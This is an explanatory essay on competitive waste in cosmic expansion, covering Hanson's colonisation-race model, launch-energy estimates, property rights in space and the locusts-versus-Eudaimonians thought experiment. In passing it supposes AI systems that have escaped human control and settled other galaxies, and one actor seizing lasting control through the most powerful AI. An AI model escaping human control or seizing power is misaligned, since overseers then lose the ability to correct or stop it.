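# Does competitive waste in cosmic expansion end when the frontier closes?

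## What is competitive waste, and what would it mean for it to end?

Competitive waste in cosmic expansion is whatever spacefaring powers spend, destroy or fail to use well only because they have rivals. The subject belongs to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to how the far future goes, and draws on economics, evolutionary theory and physics. Since the late 1990s, writers in this area have worried that several independent powers spreading out from Earth or elsewhere might use up much of what they were racing to own. It is less clear what would happen once every star within reach has an owner.

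The prize is the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the universe is expanding, and a probe launched today could never catch up with galaxies beyond a certain distance. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, puts the reachable part at about 4 × 10^20 stars. It estimates that solar collectors around a single star could power enough computation for at least 10^25 human-equivalent lives, and that the total would be at least 10^54 years of good-quality life, though it warns that this involves "extreme handwaving". Little here depends on the exact figure, but one per cent of that many stars is still four billion billion, so even a small rate of waste is a very large loss.

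### Why there might be several powers

Some people expect a single power to take control, which would leave it with nobody to race against. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three points at which one actor could take lasting control: on Earth, through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines; in the Solar System, through a Dyson swarm (a huge cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun); and in the galaxy, by reaching the other stars first. The essay argues that a small lead in building the swarm would compound, because captured energy can be used to build more collectors. In its model, a rival who starts four years late needs about 80 times the leader's initial investment to catch up. The essay estimates that the long-term future is about 70 per cent determined on Earth and 30 per cent in the Solar System,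 with almost none of it determined by the contest between the stars. If these estimates are right, a many-sided race for the galaxy is unlikely.

There are reasons to doubt them. One reader commented on the essay that no faction with the technology would wait a year while another grew, so none would gain a decisive lead. Unity at the start may not last, either. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, points out that once growth and innovation near Earth slow down, the centre can no longer overtake and punish colonists who defy it. If those colonists are also moving away fast, its threats and rewards reach them too late to control what they do. Rivals also need not come from Earth. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), whose account of war between galaxies is the most detailed used here, considers both unfriendly aliens and AI systems that have escaped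 human control and settled other galaxies.

### The frontier phase and the settled phase

The frontier phase is the period when reachable territory is still unclaimed and powers race to take it. In Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so the first to land gets it. The settled phase begins when all the reachable territory in a region has an owner.

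The change comes at different times in different places. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so the Milky Way could be full for more than a million years before its first probe reached Andromeda. Galaxies near the edge of the endowment would still be open billions of years after that.

A region can also have an owner and still be within its neighbours' reach. Millidge expects a long period between colonisation and the time when cosmic expansion separates the galaxies for good, during which owners can still watch, threaten and strike one another. Most of the disagreement about competitive waste is about this period.

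### What counts as waste, and which forms could stop

Competitive waste is the use of resources that a power would not have used without rivals. A civilisation alone in the universe would still hurry, since delay lets more galaxies slip out of reach, so only the extra haste caused by rivals counts as waste. Some defensive equipment would also be useful without rivals. Millidge notes that even a peaceful civilisation would want much of the same sensor network to guard against natural hazards and do science.

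If one power takes a star from another and puts it to equally good use, the only waste is what the two of them spent and destroyed in the process. In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative, and competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when nobody burns anything needlessly. Competitive waste is the first kind. His "locusts", agents that value expansion or the capture of resources above all and will burn resources to get it, don't fit this distinction well, because they don't regard the burning as a loss.

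Five forms of waste are worth distinguishing. *Racing* means using up resources to arrive sooner, or in greater numbers, than somebody else. *Arming* means building weapons and fortifications and keeping constant watch. *Fighting* uses up the weapons and destroys what they hit.

An owner can also lose a good deal without building or firing anything, by living less productively to avoid being an easy target. This loss is *efficiency given up for safety*. In Millidge's account, a cautious galactic civilisation avoids settling densely around stars, because an enemy can predict their positions millions of years ahead. It scatters into mobile habitats instead, so it uses energy less efficiently and its parts communicate more slowly, which limits how powerful any one mind can become.

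*Deliberate destruction*, finally, is damage done for some reason other than gaining territory, such as hatred or the wish to make a threat believable. It is a separate category because it may take few resources even where conquest would take many. Hanson allows that an attacker might be able to destroy a settled star system with long-distance weapons, using resources it could spare, but would gain none of the system's resources.

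When a region runs out of free territory, the race to claim that region has to stop, but other kinds of competitive waste can continue. A galaxy with no free stars left can still put resources into a race further out, and Hanson expects colonists who have fallen behind the leading edge to take risks with long odds to get back to it. Fighting could also stop if owners find that conquest uses more resources than it brings in. Some fighting is part of frontier expansion anyway, such as the struggle over newly occupied star systems.

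It is harder to say whether arming would end when the frontier closes. The closing removes one reason for weapons, but by then every owner has something to guard. Powers give up efficiency for safety because they fear attack, which has no direct link to free territory. They may do so mostly in the settled phase, because a power that has built little has little to scatter for protection. Deliberate destruction doesn't depend on free territory either.

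### The accounting

Competitive waste that falls in the frontier phase and then stops is a one-time toll. Waste that goes on taking a share of resources throughout the settled phase is a permanent drain. Let E be the endowment, t the share of it that the toll takes, and d the share of the remainder that powers lose afterwards. Then

value left = E × (1 − t) × (1 − d)

The terms multiply because the drain applies only to what the toll leaves. Suppose E is 100 and the race consumes a quarter of it, so that 75 units enter the settled phase. If d is 1 per cent, the drain takes 0.75 and leaves 74.25, so the race accounts for nearly all of the loss. If d is 50 per cent, the drain takes 37.5 and leaves 37.5, so more is wasted in the settled phase than in the race. The drain exceeds the toll whenever d is greater than t / (1 − t), which is one third for a toll of 25 per cent. If the toll is half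 the endowment or more, the drain cannot exceed it, because at most half the endowment remains.

The formula makes two simplifications. It treats value as proportional to resources, so efficiency given up for safety has to be counted as an equivalent share of resources. For example, if an owner's scattered habitats yield nine tenths of what a dense settlement would have, that loss alone gives a d of 10 per cent. The formula also uses a single t and a single d, though both would differ between a region that filled up early and one that powers contested for a billion years.

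A permanent drain need not outweigh a one-time loss, because the endowment is a stock, and each unit of it can be used or wasted only once. An owner who diverts 1 per cent of each unit to defence as it uses that unit will have lost 1 per cent of the stock at the end, whether the stock lasted a billion years or a trillion. Using the stock more slowly spreads the same loss over a longer time. However long the settled phase lasts, d cannot exceed 100 per cent. The loss would be unlimited if the owner instead received 100 new units every year forever and lost one of them to defence each year.

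Length does matter for losses that accumulate over time. Suppose an owner has 75 units and must use 0.75 units every billion years to maintain its defences, however little else it consumes. It will have lost 1 per cent of its stock after one billion years and half after fifty billion. The risk of deliberate destruction also accumulates. If the chance of losing everything is 1 per cent per billion years, the chance of avoiding that loss for fifty billion years is about 60 per cent.

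Other factors have the opposite effect. If an owner uses 40 per cent of its stock while rivals can still reach it, devotes a tenth of that to defence, and needs no defence afterwards, d is only 4 per cent, even if the owner lives off the rest for a very long time. So the length of the settled phase alone does not show which loss is larger. That also depends on whether the amount used for defence grows with the owner's use of its stock or with time, and on how much of the stock is left when the danger passes.

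### Two answers

In a talk based on Millidge's essay, Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sets out the view that the long-term division of the universe depends almost entirely on a settlement phase of perhaps a few million years, and that whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it. On this view, the result is a stable patchwork in which few of the universe's resources go to waste in the long run.

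This view is strong because it assumes little about anyone's character. If territory is defence-dominant, meaning that holding it takes far fewer resources than seizing it, then aggression is a poor way to pursue nearly any goal an owner might have. Millidge gives the example of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to turn matter into paperclips. It would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded its neighbours than if it converted its own galaxy. Wiblin adds that powers that object to what a neighbour is doing could probably get the change they want with fewer resources through negotiation or trade. Hanson's picture of the frontier is far bleaker, but in it, too, the first settlers of a star system hold it indefinitely. On this view, d is close to zero, and anyone who wants to reduce the waste should focus on the race.

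The rival view is that the closing of the frontier only changes the form that rivalry takes. The strongest version accepts that conquest isn't worthwhile, since defence takes fewer resources than attack, but holds that defence is still needed everywhere for as long as an attack is possible. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that wars between star systems will favour the defender and be few, but that each system will still bear a "standing army resource cost", because a system that stopped defending itself could be destroyed without warning. Estimates of the danger can easily leave this out. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives defence dominance a probability of about 80 per cent and concludes that letting locusts compete freely loses about 20 per cent of the value in expectation. That estimate omits the resources that owners would use on defence in the 80 per cent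 of cases where defence dominates.

Scarcity is another reason to expect rivalry to persist. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a blog post, reports an argument by Robin Hanson and the futurist Anders Sandberg that expansion into space cannot keep pace with exponential growth. After a million years of spreading at a steady speed, a sphere of settlement needs another million to become eight times as large, but a population growing at 1 per cent a year does so in about 210 years. Once the frontier closes, the territory stops growing, and a group can keep multiplying only at the expense of others inside the same borders. Hanson allows for something similar when he writes that local selection may eventually favour some kinds of settled behaviour over others, though he does not work out which.

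*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, criticizes the darkest form of this view. It calls his picture of the spacefaring future "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a common power over them live in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting. The reply argues that this picture is largely flawed and unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. It still accepts that any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future should include the risk of suffering on a vast scale.

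## How does a race for unclaimed territory burn resources?

The best-known account of waste in the frontier phase is the mathematical model in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In the model, a seed (a probe that carries what it needs to start an economy) lands at an oasis (a star or any other place rich in usable matter and energy). The seed grows into a colony by turning local material into mines, factories and power collectors. Once the colony is large enough, it builds new seeds and launches them at oases further out. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors repeat the process.

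In Hanson's model, everyone has the same technology, and it no longer improves. Lineages differ only in how they use it: how long a colony grows before launching seeds, how many it builds, how fast they fly and how well it armours them. The argument requires colonists to vary, to have descendants who resemble them, and to be free of any common control, but most of them need not want to win a race. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose methods gave the highest average speed a lineage can sustain, including stops, because all the others will have fallen behind.

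A small difference in speed is enough to decide who reaches new territory first. Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, a lineage that averages 51 per cent of the speed of light (0.51c) arrives about 3,900 years before one that averages 0.50c. The slower lineage is then still nearly 2,000 light years short, and the faster one has had first choice of the stars in between.

A head start can cancel this advantage, so a slight edge in speed matters most in a very long race. If the slower lineage had left 4,000 years earlier, it would have reached the far side first. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), a study of expansion through the whole universe, compares a strategy that spreads at 0.50c and takes 10 million years to fill the space its probes reach with one that spreads at 0.52c but takes 100 million. The slower strategy holds more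 of the universe early on, but the faster one eventually overtakes it, after a little over two billion years if we ignore the expansion of space.

### The equations

A colony that has grown for a time s has resources R(s) to spend on seeds, after paying for its launching equipment. Each seed costs C, which depends on its speed v and on its "hardness", or resistance to damage in flight. The colony can therefore launch N = R(s) / C seeds. Let A be the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive a flight of distance x. The average number of survivors per colony is then

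G = N / A = R(s) / (C × A)

The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, if s includes the time a seed takes to stop. The lineage's average speed is x/T. At the leading edge, where every oasis ahead is still free, selection favours the strategy that solves this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

The condition G ≥ 1 means that the lineage at least replaces itself. Hanson's first result is that the winners only just replace themselves, with an average of one seed from each oasis surviving to found a new colony.

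A lineage that barely replaces itself can beat one that multiplies if it spreads faster. Suppose that seeds fly 100 light years at 0.5c and that one in ten survives. A patient colony grows for 400 years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which 100 survive, so its lineage advances 100 light years every 600 years, or at about 0.17c. An impatient colony launches after 200 years, when it can build only ten seeds. Only one survives on average, but its lineage advances at 0.25c. By the time the patient lineage's many descendants arrive, the impatient one will already have been to the best stars. Any lineage with more survivors than it needs to replace itself can trade some of them for speed, and those that do pull ahead.

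The waste arises because a colony at the edge puts what it has built into seeds and loses nearly all of them, leaving one successor. In a plain-language summary of the model, Hanson writes that great growth at the oases "is matched by great death between them". Colonists would devote a lot of resources to reducing those deaths. If the risk is the same for every light year, halving it raises a seed's chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. A colony should then accept a million hardened seeds in place of a trillion plain ones, even if each takes a million times the resources to make.

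The solution also gives the speed of the whole wave, w. Let g be the growth rate of a colony's resources at the moment it launches, and m the rate at which seeds are dying, per light year, at the end of their flight. Then

1/w = 1/v + m/g

The left-hand side is the number of years the wave takes to advance one light year. The right-hand side is the flying time for that light year plus the time a colony needs to replace the seeds that die on the way. If seeds fly at 0.5c, die at 1 per cent per light year and come from colonies growing at 1 per cent a year, each light year takes 2 years of flight and 1 year of regrowth, so the wave moves at a third of the speed of light. A lineage that spends resources on comfort has less for speed, armour or growth, and so falls behind.

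Even racers should wait while their colony's growth is still speeding up, because a short delay produces enough extra seeds to make up for the lost time. If the risk in flight is constant, colonists launch only once growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that racers starting from Earth would not leave the Solar System in earnest until growth here had slowed.

### Falling behind the edge

Bad luck pushes most lineages off the leading edge and into regions where others have already landed. Let Q be the chance that a surviving seed finds its oasis free. A colony then founds G × Q new colonies on average. If U is the value to colonists of founding a colony at a given place and time, they choose the waiting time, distance, speed and hardness that satisfy

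U(now) = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(next generation)

U is higher nearer the edge, and congestion lowers Q. Each generation stays longer at its oasis than the one before. If hardness is fixed, it also sends out more seeds, at a lower speed. Colonists settle for poorer kinds of oasis and spend more to find out which ones are free. They won't accept growth below a certain rate, so some oases stay empty.

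In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds more conflict to this picture. Colonists at the front probably interact little, but those behind them put more into manoeuvring, fighting and defence, and some may live as parasites or predators on other people's expansion. The race may also reward cooperation among relatives. Hanson imagines "threads", long corridors of settled space behind a patch of the frontier, whose members keep outsiders out and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. A thread would face congestion only along its surface, though it would still have to race its neighbours.

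### Why nobody owns a star in advance

All of this depends on the absence of enforceable property rights in unsettled oases. If a colony could own a distant star before reaching it, its seeds could use as few resources as it liked on the journey and lose nothing by arriving late. The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, mentions a parallel in US homesteading law, which let people turn public land into private property by settling it and so gave them a reason to spend resources competing for it. Some have argued that premature settlement used up a large part of the land's value. But early settlers on Earth built roads and towns that helped later ones. Hanson assumes that there is little such benefit in space, which makes haste there look worse.

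The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that colonists near the frontier could police one another. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) answered that property rights could affect the colonization wave only by slowing it, which would let cheats slip ahead. The resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead, and the cheats would have launched their own seeds before any enforcers arrived. Dai thought that law-abiding colonists might shun and attack the cheats' descendants wherever they met them. Hanson replied that law-abiding colonists would have to treat every probe of unproven ancestry as an outlaw, and that colonists who stayed ahead might not care.

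Dai also pointed out that colonists with a common ancestry might hold large stretches of the frontier, so that violations would occur only at the borders. Hanson agreed that this could make enforcement easier within each stretch, but thought the colonists there would still fear falling behind their neighbours. On that view, no one could safely slow down unless the whole frontier were united. If powers instead divided the stars by a perfectly enforced agreement before setting out, each could choose its own pace. Its behaviour would then depend on its values, which Hanson said he did not know how to predict.

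### What the wave leaves behind

The race burns only some resources. Hanson (1999) explained in *Burning Cosmic Commons*, another mailing-list post, that the wave uses up those on which a new colony can grow quickly. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, the wave might leave systems with plenty of asteroids and few comets. Enclosing a star to collect most of its light may take too long to help a colony keep up, so the first wave might leave most starlight unused. The 1998 paper compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

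In that paper, Hanson assumes that colonists left behind among the trunks keep their ancestors' preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. If a launch has slowed growth at an oasis, those who remain there want to leave as soon as they can. The result is a large, quiet region with a few untouched oases, many used-up ones and the wrecks of failed seeds. In this scenario, the stragglers keep racing long after the frontier in their own region has closed.

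Slower colonists could follow and live on what the first wave ignored. Hanson calls his neglect of such later waves perhaps the most serious gap in the paper. They might take a long time to arrive. A wave from the same origin moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would have covered only about half the volume the first had. In the 1999 post, Hanson accepts that third and fourth waves could follow, and that eventually everything "gets filled in with life that hangs around for a long time".

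By 2008 Hanson had a quicker route to the same result. A lineage can stay competitive even if its colonies far behind the edge sometimes divert a tiny fraction of their resources to colonists who give up the chase and stay, so selection works only weakly against this. If a few people stayed at every occupied oasis, all of them would soon be well developed. Even if people stayed at only a few oases, those could send seeds to their deserted neighbours, and the region would fill up only a little later. Hanson thinks that such diversions are likely and that they would turn far-behind regions from "dead and empty to lively and full". It is hard to predict what these people would be like, because they would exist despite the selection that shaped everyone at the front.

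The 2008 version fits much better with the idea that racing causes a one-time loss. The racers take the resources that support fast growth as they pass, and people with other aims live on the rest. But in both versions the frontier is still moving, and Hanson does not work out what committed racers would do once no frontier remained.

In *After the games are over*, Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016) modelled a population of animals, some fast dispersers and some slow, spreading into empty territory. When speed carried no disadvantage and crowding limited growth, the fast type kept a larger share than it had started with, long after the territory was full. A disadvantage that applied only while there was room to grow made a modest difference. When speed made the fast type a worse competitor in crowded conditions, the slow type eventually took over everywhere. By analogy, racing habits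 would die out in the settled phase only if they were a handicap then. The analogy is loose, because animals go on mixing and replacing one another after the front has passed, while Hanson's first settlers keep their oases.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Selection at a moving edge does happen. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread through artificial landscapes and, in some populations, prevented the best dispersers from collecting at the front. After ten generations, the other populations had spread 8.9 per cent farther. Evidence from the wild is generally less direct. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that most field studies measure the overall rate of spread, or bodily and behavioural traits that plausibly affect it. These studies don't show that civilisations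 pass on their habits as reliably as beetles pass on their ability to disperse.

The assumption of little coordination is easier to satisfy than it sounds. To suppress the race, a central government might have to keep every colonist close to one standard personality for a million years. Hanson notes that one or two lineages determined above all to win could be enough to set the pace, given enough generations. Still, he claims only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a later paper that Hanson co-wrote, again appeals to competitive pressure for speed, but grants that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of entering such a regime. That is a serious limitation for a forecast about Earth's descendants, though it hardly affects predictions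 about which of many alien civilisations will fill the most space.

The assumption of short hops looks weaker to me than the one about coordination. With hops of 100 light years, a lineage crosses the galaxy in a thousand generations, which gives selection ample time to act, but with hops of 10,000 light years it takes only ten. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, objects that long-range launches leave few generations, so the pressures may lead to different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, discusses the extreme case, in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, though it favours a method with more stages. If direct launches work, the evolutionary argument barely applies, because there are almost no generations over which selection can act. The initial powers might still race out of choice or fear.

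The model is also hard to extend beyond one galaxy. Hanson assumes that nobody can build a seed that travels a million light years quickly and reliably, but even Andromeda is farther away than that. He expects the wave to slow outside the galaxy, where colonists would stay longer at each stop and value dwarf galaxies as places to restock. If there are too few stopping places, the same limit on range that produces so many generations inside a galaxy makes it hard for colonists to leave. Seeds that could cross the gap in one flight could also cross the Milky Way in one, so the long series of short hops would be unnecessary.

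Finally, to move on, colonists must consume local resources in a way that prevents anyone from quickly reusing them. A lineage that consumes too much could destroy itself before it launches anything. Starling and Forgan (2013), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, simulated civilisations that ranged from "mutualists", which look after their home planet, to "parasites", which exploit it. With no travel between stars, extreme mutualists outnumbered extreme parasites by about five to one, because parasites more often destroyed themselves. When parasites could travel at up to a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, they became the most numerous type, and at up to a thousandth they dominated. The simulation only weakly supports Hanson, because Starling and Forgan assumed that more parasitic civilisations travel faster and let only parasites colonise other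 stars.

If a launch needs only a small fraction of a star system, the fastest lineages can leave nearly everything for people who stay, and selection for speed does little harm. Hanson's model can't determine how large that fraction is, because its cost, growth and mortality functions are mostly abstract. He specifies whether each function rises or falls and how it curves, but not its physical values. The model therefore gives reasons to expect racers to spend heavily on speed, but no value for t, the share of the endowment that the race would take.

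## How much of the endowment would a race consume?

To estimate t, we need to know how much of the endowment it would take to send a probe to every place worth claiming, and how much extra rivals would use to beat each other there. The first amount looks tiny by cosmic standards. The second is much less certain, and it is the source of most of the disagreement about the toll.

### The launch budget

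Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated the resources needed to send probes directly from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm in about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, so a probe needs no fuel to set off. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself, and eventually a whole colony, from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit.

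The probe needs fuel to stop. An antimatter rocket needs a starting mass of about 3 kilograms to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from 0.99c. A fusion rocket needs nearly 14 tonnes to stop from 0.8c, and over a billion tonnes to stop from 0.99c. A fission rocket would need a starting mass greater than Jupiter's to stop from 0.99c. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assign each type of rocket a speed from which it can stop with a practical amount of fuel.

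Dust increases the number of probes. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram could destroy one. The number a civilisation must launch for one to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the longest flights at 0.99c, with a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 probes per galaxy, and allow two per galaxy at the lower speeds. The table gives the time the launches would take if they used the swarm's entire output.

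| Rocket used for stopping | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes | Time, 30-gram replicators | Time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Even 11,400 years is only about two millionths of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left as an ordinary star, and the plan uses only one star's output.

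The 500-tonne figures are less certain because Armstrong and Sandberg give the heavy probes the same number of spares as the light ones, a choice they admit is arbitrary. The number of copies needed, R, grows exponentially with a probe's frontal area, so one with ten square centimetres and no better protection would need hundreds of trillions of copies for each distant galaxy. A launch that uses few resources therefore requires probes that are very thin or well shielded.

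Even a heavier design would use little of the endowment if the shielding works. Suppose a civilisation launches a trillion 50-tonne probes, over 200 for each reachable galaxy, and each brakes by pushing a magnetic field against the thin gas around its target. At 0.9c, their combined kinetic energy is about half a year of the Sun's output, before losses in the launchers. At 0.999c, it is about eight years' output.

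### What more speed would buy

A probe moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)c² per kilogram, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. This energy rises without limit as v approaches c, while the benefits of going faster level off. The travel times in the table below ignore the expansion of space. The last two columns give the volume a probe could reach, as a share of what it could reach at the speed of light.

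| Speed | Energy per unit of mass | Time to cross a billion light years | Reach at constant speed | Reach when coasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.29c² | 1,111 million years | 73% | about 24% |
| 0.99c | 6.1c² | 1,010 million years | 97% | about 65% |
| 0.999c | 21.4c² | 1,001 million years | 99.7% | about 88% |

The constant-speed column assumes that distance is proportional to speed, and volume to the cube of distance. This approximation works for a probe that maintains its speed relative to the galaxies around it, but a coasting probe loses speed relative to them as the universe expands. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched at 0.99c and left to coast could reach galaxies now 4.09 billion parsecs away (a parsec is about 3.26 light years), compared with about 4.7 billion for light. It could therefore reach roughly two thirds of the volume that light could, rather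 than the 97 per cent given by the constant-speed approximation. Solving their equations for the other two speeds gives the rest of the coasting column.

A civilisation with coasting probes therefore gains more from speed than the cube approximation implies, but stops can partly substitute for speed. According to *Space races*, a probe launched at 0.5c could get 86 per cent farther by stopping every billion years to launch a successor. Even continuous acceleration would add only 90 per cent. Only one successor, plus spares, has to be launched at each stop.

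A civilisation with no rivals would also spend energy to extend its reach, but rivals add a reason to care about when it arrives. On a flight of a billion light years, travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c saves about 9 million years and takes 3.5 times the energy. Going at 0.9999c saves less than another million years and more than triples the energy again. A lone civilisation might not think 9 million years worth the extra energy, but for two rivals that time could decide who owns a galaxy.

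Materials limit how fast the probes in this contest can travel. *Space races* estimates that at 0.87c, gas between the stars would deliver about 46 kilowatts to each square metre of a probe's front, over 30 times the power of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A metre-long cylinder with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 0.99995c (γ = 96). Collisions with dust set another speed limit, which is higher for heavier probes.

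A simple formula in the same paper shows why large figures for speed can mislead. If racers turn a fraction f of their launch stock into probes and convert all the rest to energy, the probes travel at

v = c × √(1 − f²)

Because γ = 1/f, over 95 per cent of the launch stock becomes energy at 0.999c, but the launch stock may be a tiny part of the endowment. A civilisation that needs more can harvest a larger region first, and the radius of that region grows only with the cube root of γ − 1. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million would make the radius 464 times as large. *Space races* concludes that racers would use very little of the reachable universe for propulsion.

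### Rivals who start together

Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's resources. The richer group can send as many probes to the same targets and use its surplus to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. If the poorer group concentrates on a few prized galaxies, the richer one can do the same, though it may have to leave other targets for later. In *Space races*, the better-resourced group shuts the other out completely. This could involve very little waste, because a group that knows it will lose gains nothing by launching, and if it doesn't launch, the richer group has no need to race.

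This result doesn't hold under secrecy, because the poorer group can choose targets at random or launch before anyone notices. It also doesn't hold at the speed limit, when both groups' probes fly as fast as materials allow, because a richer group can't then arrive earlier by using more energy. It can only send more probes and hope that one gets through sooner or that the other side's fail. *Space races* calls such probes "lottery tickets", and they are one of two exceptions to its conclusion that a race uses few resources. The other is an attempt to get through a region so dangerous that almost every probe fails. In either case, extra probes could use up any quantity of resources.

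Competition doesn't always reward haste. A later launch at v₂ overtakes an earlier one at v₁ if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > delay

where L is the distance. Over a billion light years, near the speed of light, going faster by a billionth of c makes up for a delay of about a year. Rivals who expect their technology to improve may therefore both wait until it stops improving.

They can also use the time to gather fuel. In one example from *Space races*, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 0.83c and arrives after about 240 years. Its poorer rival can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If the rival first settles nearby systems and pools their resources for a final dash, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it has to gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40, because after that the first group's head start is too large.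 The first group could prevent this by harvesting nearby systems too. When both do so, the race uses more than the original launch budget.

Rivalry also increases the number of targets. A probe that lands near the centre of a galaxy like the Milky Way needs at least 50,000 years to get descendants to the rim. A rival that aimed a probe at each star from the start could arrive thousands of years later and still take much of the outer galaxy. So racers have a reason to target individual stars rather than whole galaxies, which means many more targets. Even so, by the estimates in *Space races*, the mass-energy of one solar system could send over 5,000 tonnes of probes at about 0.96c to each star in the reachable universe.

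### Locusts and Eudaimonians

A launch that used few resources would still do little for welfare if the winners cared only about expansion. A thought experiment from 2012 imagines locusts, who care only about expanding, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. They start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. If caring about welfare slowed the Eudaimonians much, the locusts would get nearly everything.

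The Eudaimonians can avoid this by putting off what they care about. Their probes race just as the locusts' do, and their colonies start producing welfare only when there is little left to win. A probe already needs a very large store of technical knowledge, so instructions for what to do after the race might add only a billionth to its data and slow its progress by only a trillionth. By the time the locusts had gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Differences in the spacing of stars and chance collisions would affect the race far more.

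In an endless universe with fixed distances, even that handicap would eventually let the faster lineage surround the slower one and take everything beyond, after enough trillions of light years. Cosmic expansion ends the race long before then. Probes also don't have to drift towards locust values on the way, since computers can keep several copies of their instructions and correct errors by comparing them.

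Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, as long as they expected to gain more than they burned. Colonies behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems for a minute chance of getting one more seed to the front, or turn galaxies into telescopes and send the results forward to help the leaders go slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would show restraint only later, as free territory ran out, because each bit of extra speed would win less and the last colonies would have nobody left to help.

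This late restraint is valuable because most of a sphere's volume is near its surface, with 49 per cent in the outer fifth of its radius. Suppose burning stops being worthwhile once the wave has covered four fifths of the distance, and racers have by then destroyed everything behind them. The Eudaimonians would still have almost half of their territory to use. If they had half of the universe and wasted none of it, they would do half as well as they would have alone.

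The plan requires unusual foresight. Someone has to design probes that compete ruthlessly for billions of years and then stop, and the colonies have to keep what they've taken. Error correction preserves the instructions but doesn't explain why the founders would write them. They may do so because a launch takes a large collective effort, and few people would support machines that only copy themselves.

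Even if all of this works, the argument shows only that Eudaimonians can keep up with locusts. It doesn't show that the race uses few resources, because Eudaimonians would be just as competitive whether both sides burned a millionth or nine tenths of what they owned.

### Could racers burn a large share?

The argument that a race would consume little of the endowment is that a civilisation can use a tiny fraction of its resources to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, after which using more makes almost no difference. One objection, raised in an online debate, was that energy per kilogram rises without limit near the speed of light and that faster probes need more fuel to stop. This shows that racers could use a great deal of energy on speed, but not that they would want to, since going faster than, say, 99.9% of the speed of light would save very little time.

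A more serious objection is that racers can put resources into larger fleets. They could send more colony ships, escort them with warships, and fight over each new system before either side has fortified it. Extra speed stops helping once probes fly nearly as fast as light, but a larger force might keep improving a side's chances.

How much a race would consume also depends on how soon new colonies can join it. Most of the reachable mass lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies. If colonies need a long time to turn that mass into launch energy, the frontier will be out of range before they can use much of it. Starlight alone gives them little energy, since in a million years the Sun gives off less than a ten-millionth of the energy contained in its mass.

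Faster conversion would remove this limit. One proposal is to feed matter to very small black holes, which in theory turn it into radiation. A colony would first have to extract the matter from its star. For a star like the Sun, this would take tens of millions of years if powered only by the star's own light, but converting a few millionths of the star's mass would supply all the energy needed. With such technology, colonies in the middle could use most of their stock on new launches while free galaxies were still within range.

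They would do so only if racers had to advance in stages. If probes from home could reach the farthest galaxies directly, colonies along the way would find their targets already claimed. But if direct flights beyond, say, ten times the usual distance between galaxies were too risky or too slow, each new colony would have fresh territory to compete for. Racers might also collect material in flight and build more probes from it. That would be very wasteful, because they would have to accelerate the material to their own speed, probably by throwing other matter backwards. Collecting it might also slow them too much to be worthwhile.

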